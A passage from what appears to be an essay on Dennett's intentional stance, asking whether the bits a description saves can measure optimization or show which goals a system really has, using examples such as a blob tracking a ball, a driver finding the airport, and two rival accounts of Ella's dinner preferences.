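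In their calculation, half the trials use settings that send the ball left 99% of the time. The blob ends up under the ball's chute in 90% of all trials, and it can't reach the left chute by travelling right. If the settings are for left but the blob goes right, then either the blob has missed the ball or the ball has gone the wrong way. These failures account for at most 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.11 of all trials, so

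P(blob goes left | settings for left) ≥ (0.50 − 0.11) / 0.50 = 78%

The scientist can predict the blob's movements from their result without attributing a goal to the blob. McGregor and Chrisley add that she wouldn't need to refer to the result if she had a simple description of the release settings that send the ball left. So whether it is useful to reason from the result depends on the predictor, as Dennett's critics maintain. But this reasoning relies on the blob usually ending up under the ball, which is a physical fact that a perfect predictor can check by going through the trials.

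### A pattern without an amount

The number of bits a description saves isn't a good measure of the amount of optimization. The frame with nine wrong dots would contain nearly 800 bits of optimization, even though the squares aren't trying to achieve anything. The saving also depends on what the plain list records. Suppose the friend drives to the airport 100 times through different layouts and always finds the way. Listing his routes takes 1,585 bits, and we can save nearly all of them by describing him as always heading for the airport. If the list records only whether he arrived, it takes 100 bits, so we can save at most 100. The pattern passes the test with either list, but the savings differ by more than a factor of ten.

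The bit map is itself a baseline, because it uses one bit for every dot, as though black and white were equally likely. Dennett's test needs a baseline only to decide whether a description saves any bits. To measure how many bits it saves, somebody has to decide what to record and how to weight the possibilities, which is the same difficulty that arose with the tidying robot.

Description length doesn't show which outcomes are good, either. Given the maps, the routes of the perverse driver who always turns the wrong way are as easy to describe as the friend's. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* discusses how hard it is to distinguish a person who competently pursues a good outcome from one who pursues a bad outcome and reliably gets the opposite. It concludes that an agent's having preferences is "not a fact about the world" but an interpretation that somebody chooses. Dennett's rules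 favour the competent interpretation, since they attribute the desires a system ought to have. That is usually sensible, but the incompetent interpretation may take only a few more bits to state, so length alone gives little reason to reject it.

A pattern may not reveal what is doing the optimizing. Another comment on jbkjr's post describes a metal ball that seems to pursue a goal because a magnet is steering it. An observer who takes the intentional stance may predict the ball's motion well, but the ball isn't an agent by itself.

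Dennett also argues that two conflicting patterns can be equally real. He imagines Brown and Jones predicting Ella's behaviour from different accounts of what she believes and wants. Each is right often enough to make money betting on his predictions, and each treats his own failures as noise. They may disagree about whether she will order steak or lobster, and Dennett thinks there need not be a deeper fact about whose account describes her real desires.

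Suppose Ella orders the steak from a menu of eight dishes, with each dish equally likely at baseline. In Brown's account, steak is her favourite, so getting it scores 3 bits. In Jones's account, it is her sixth choice, so getting it scores −log₂(6/8), or 0.42 bits. A Martian could have predicted her order, and could confirm that each account is shorter than a list of everything she has ever ordered. If Dennett is right, the Martian could discover no further fact that would make one of the two scores correct.
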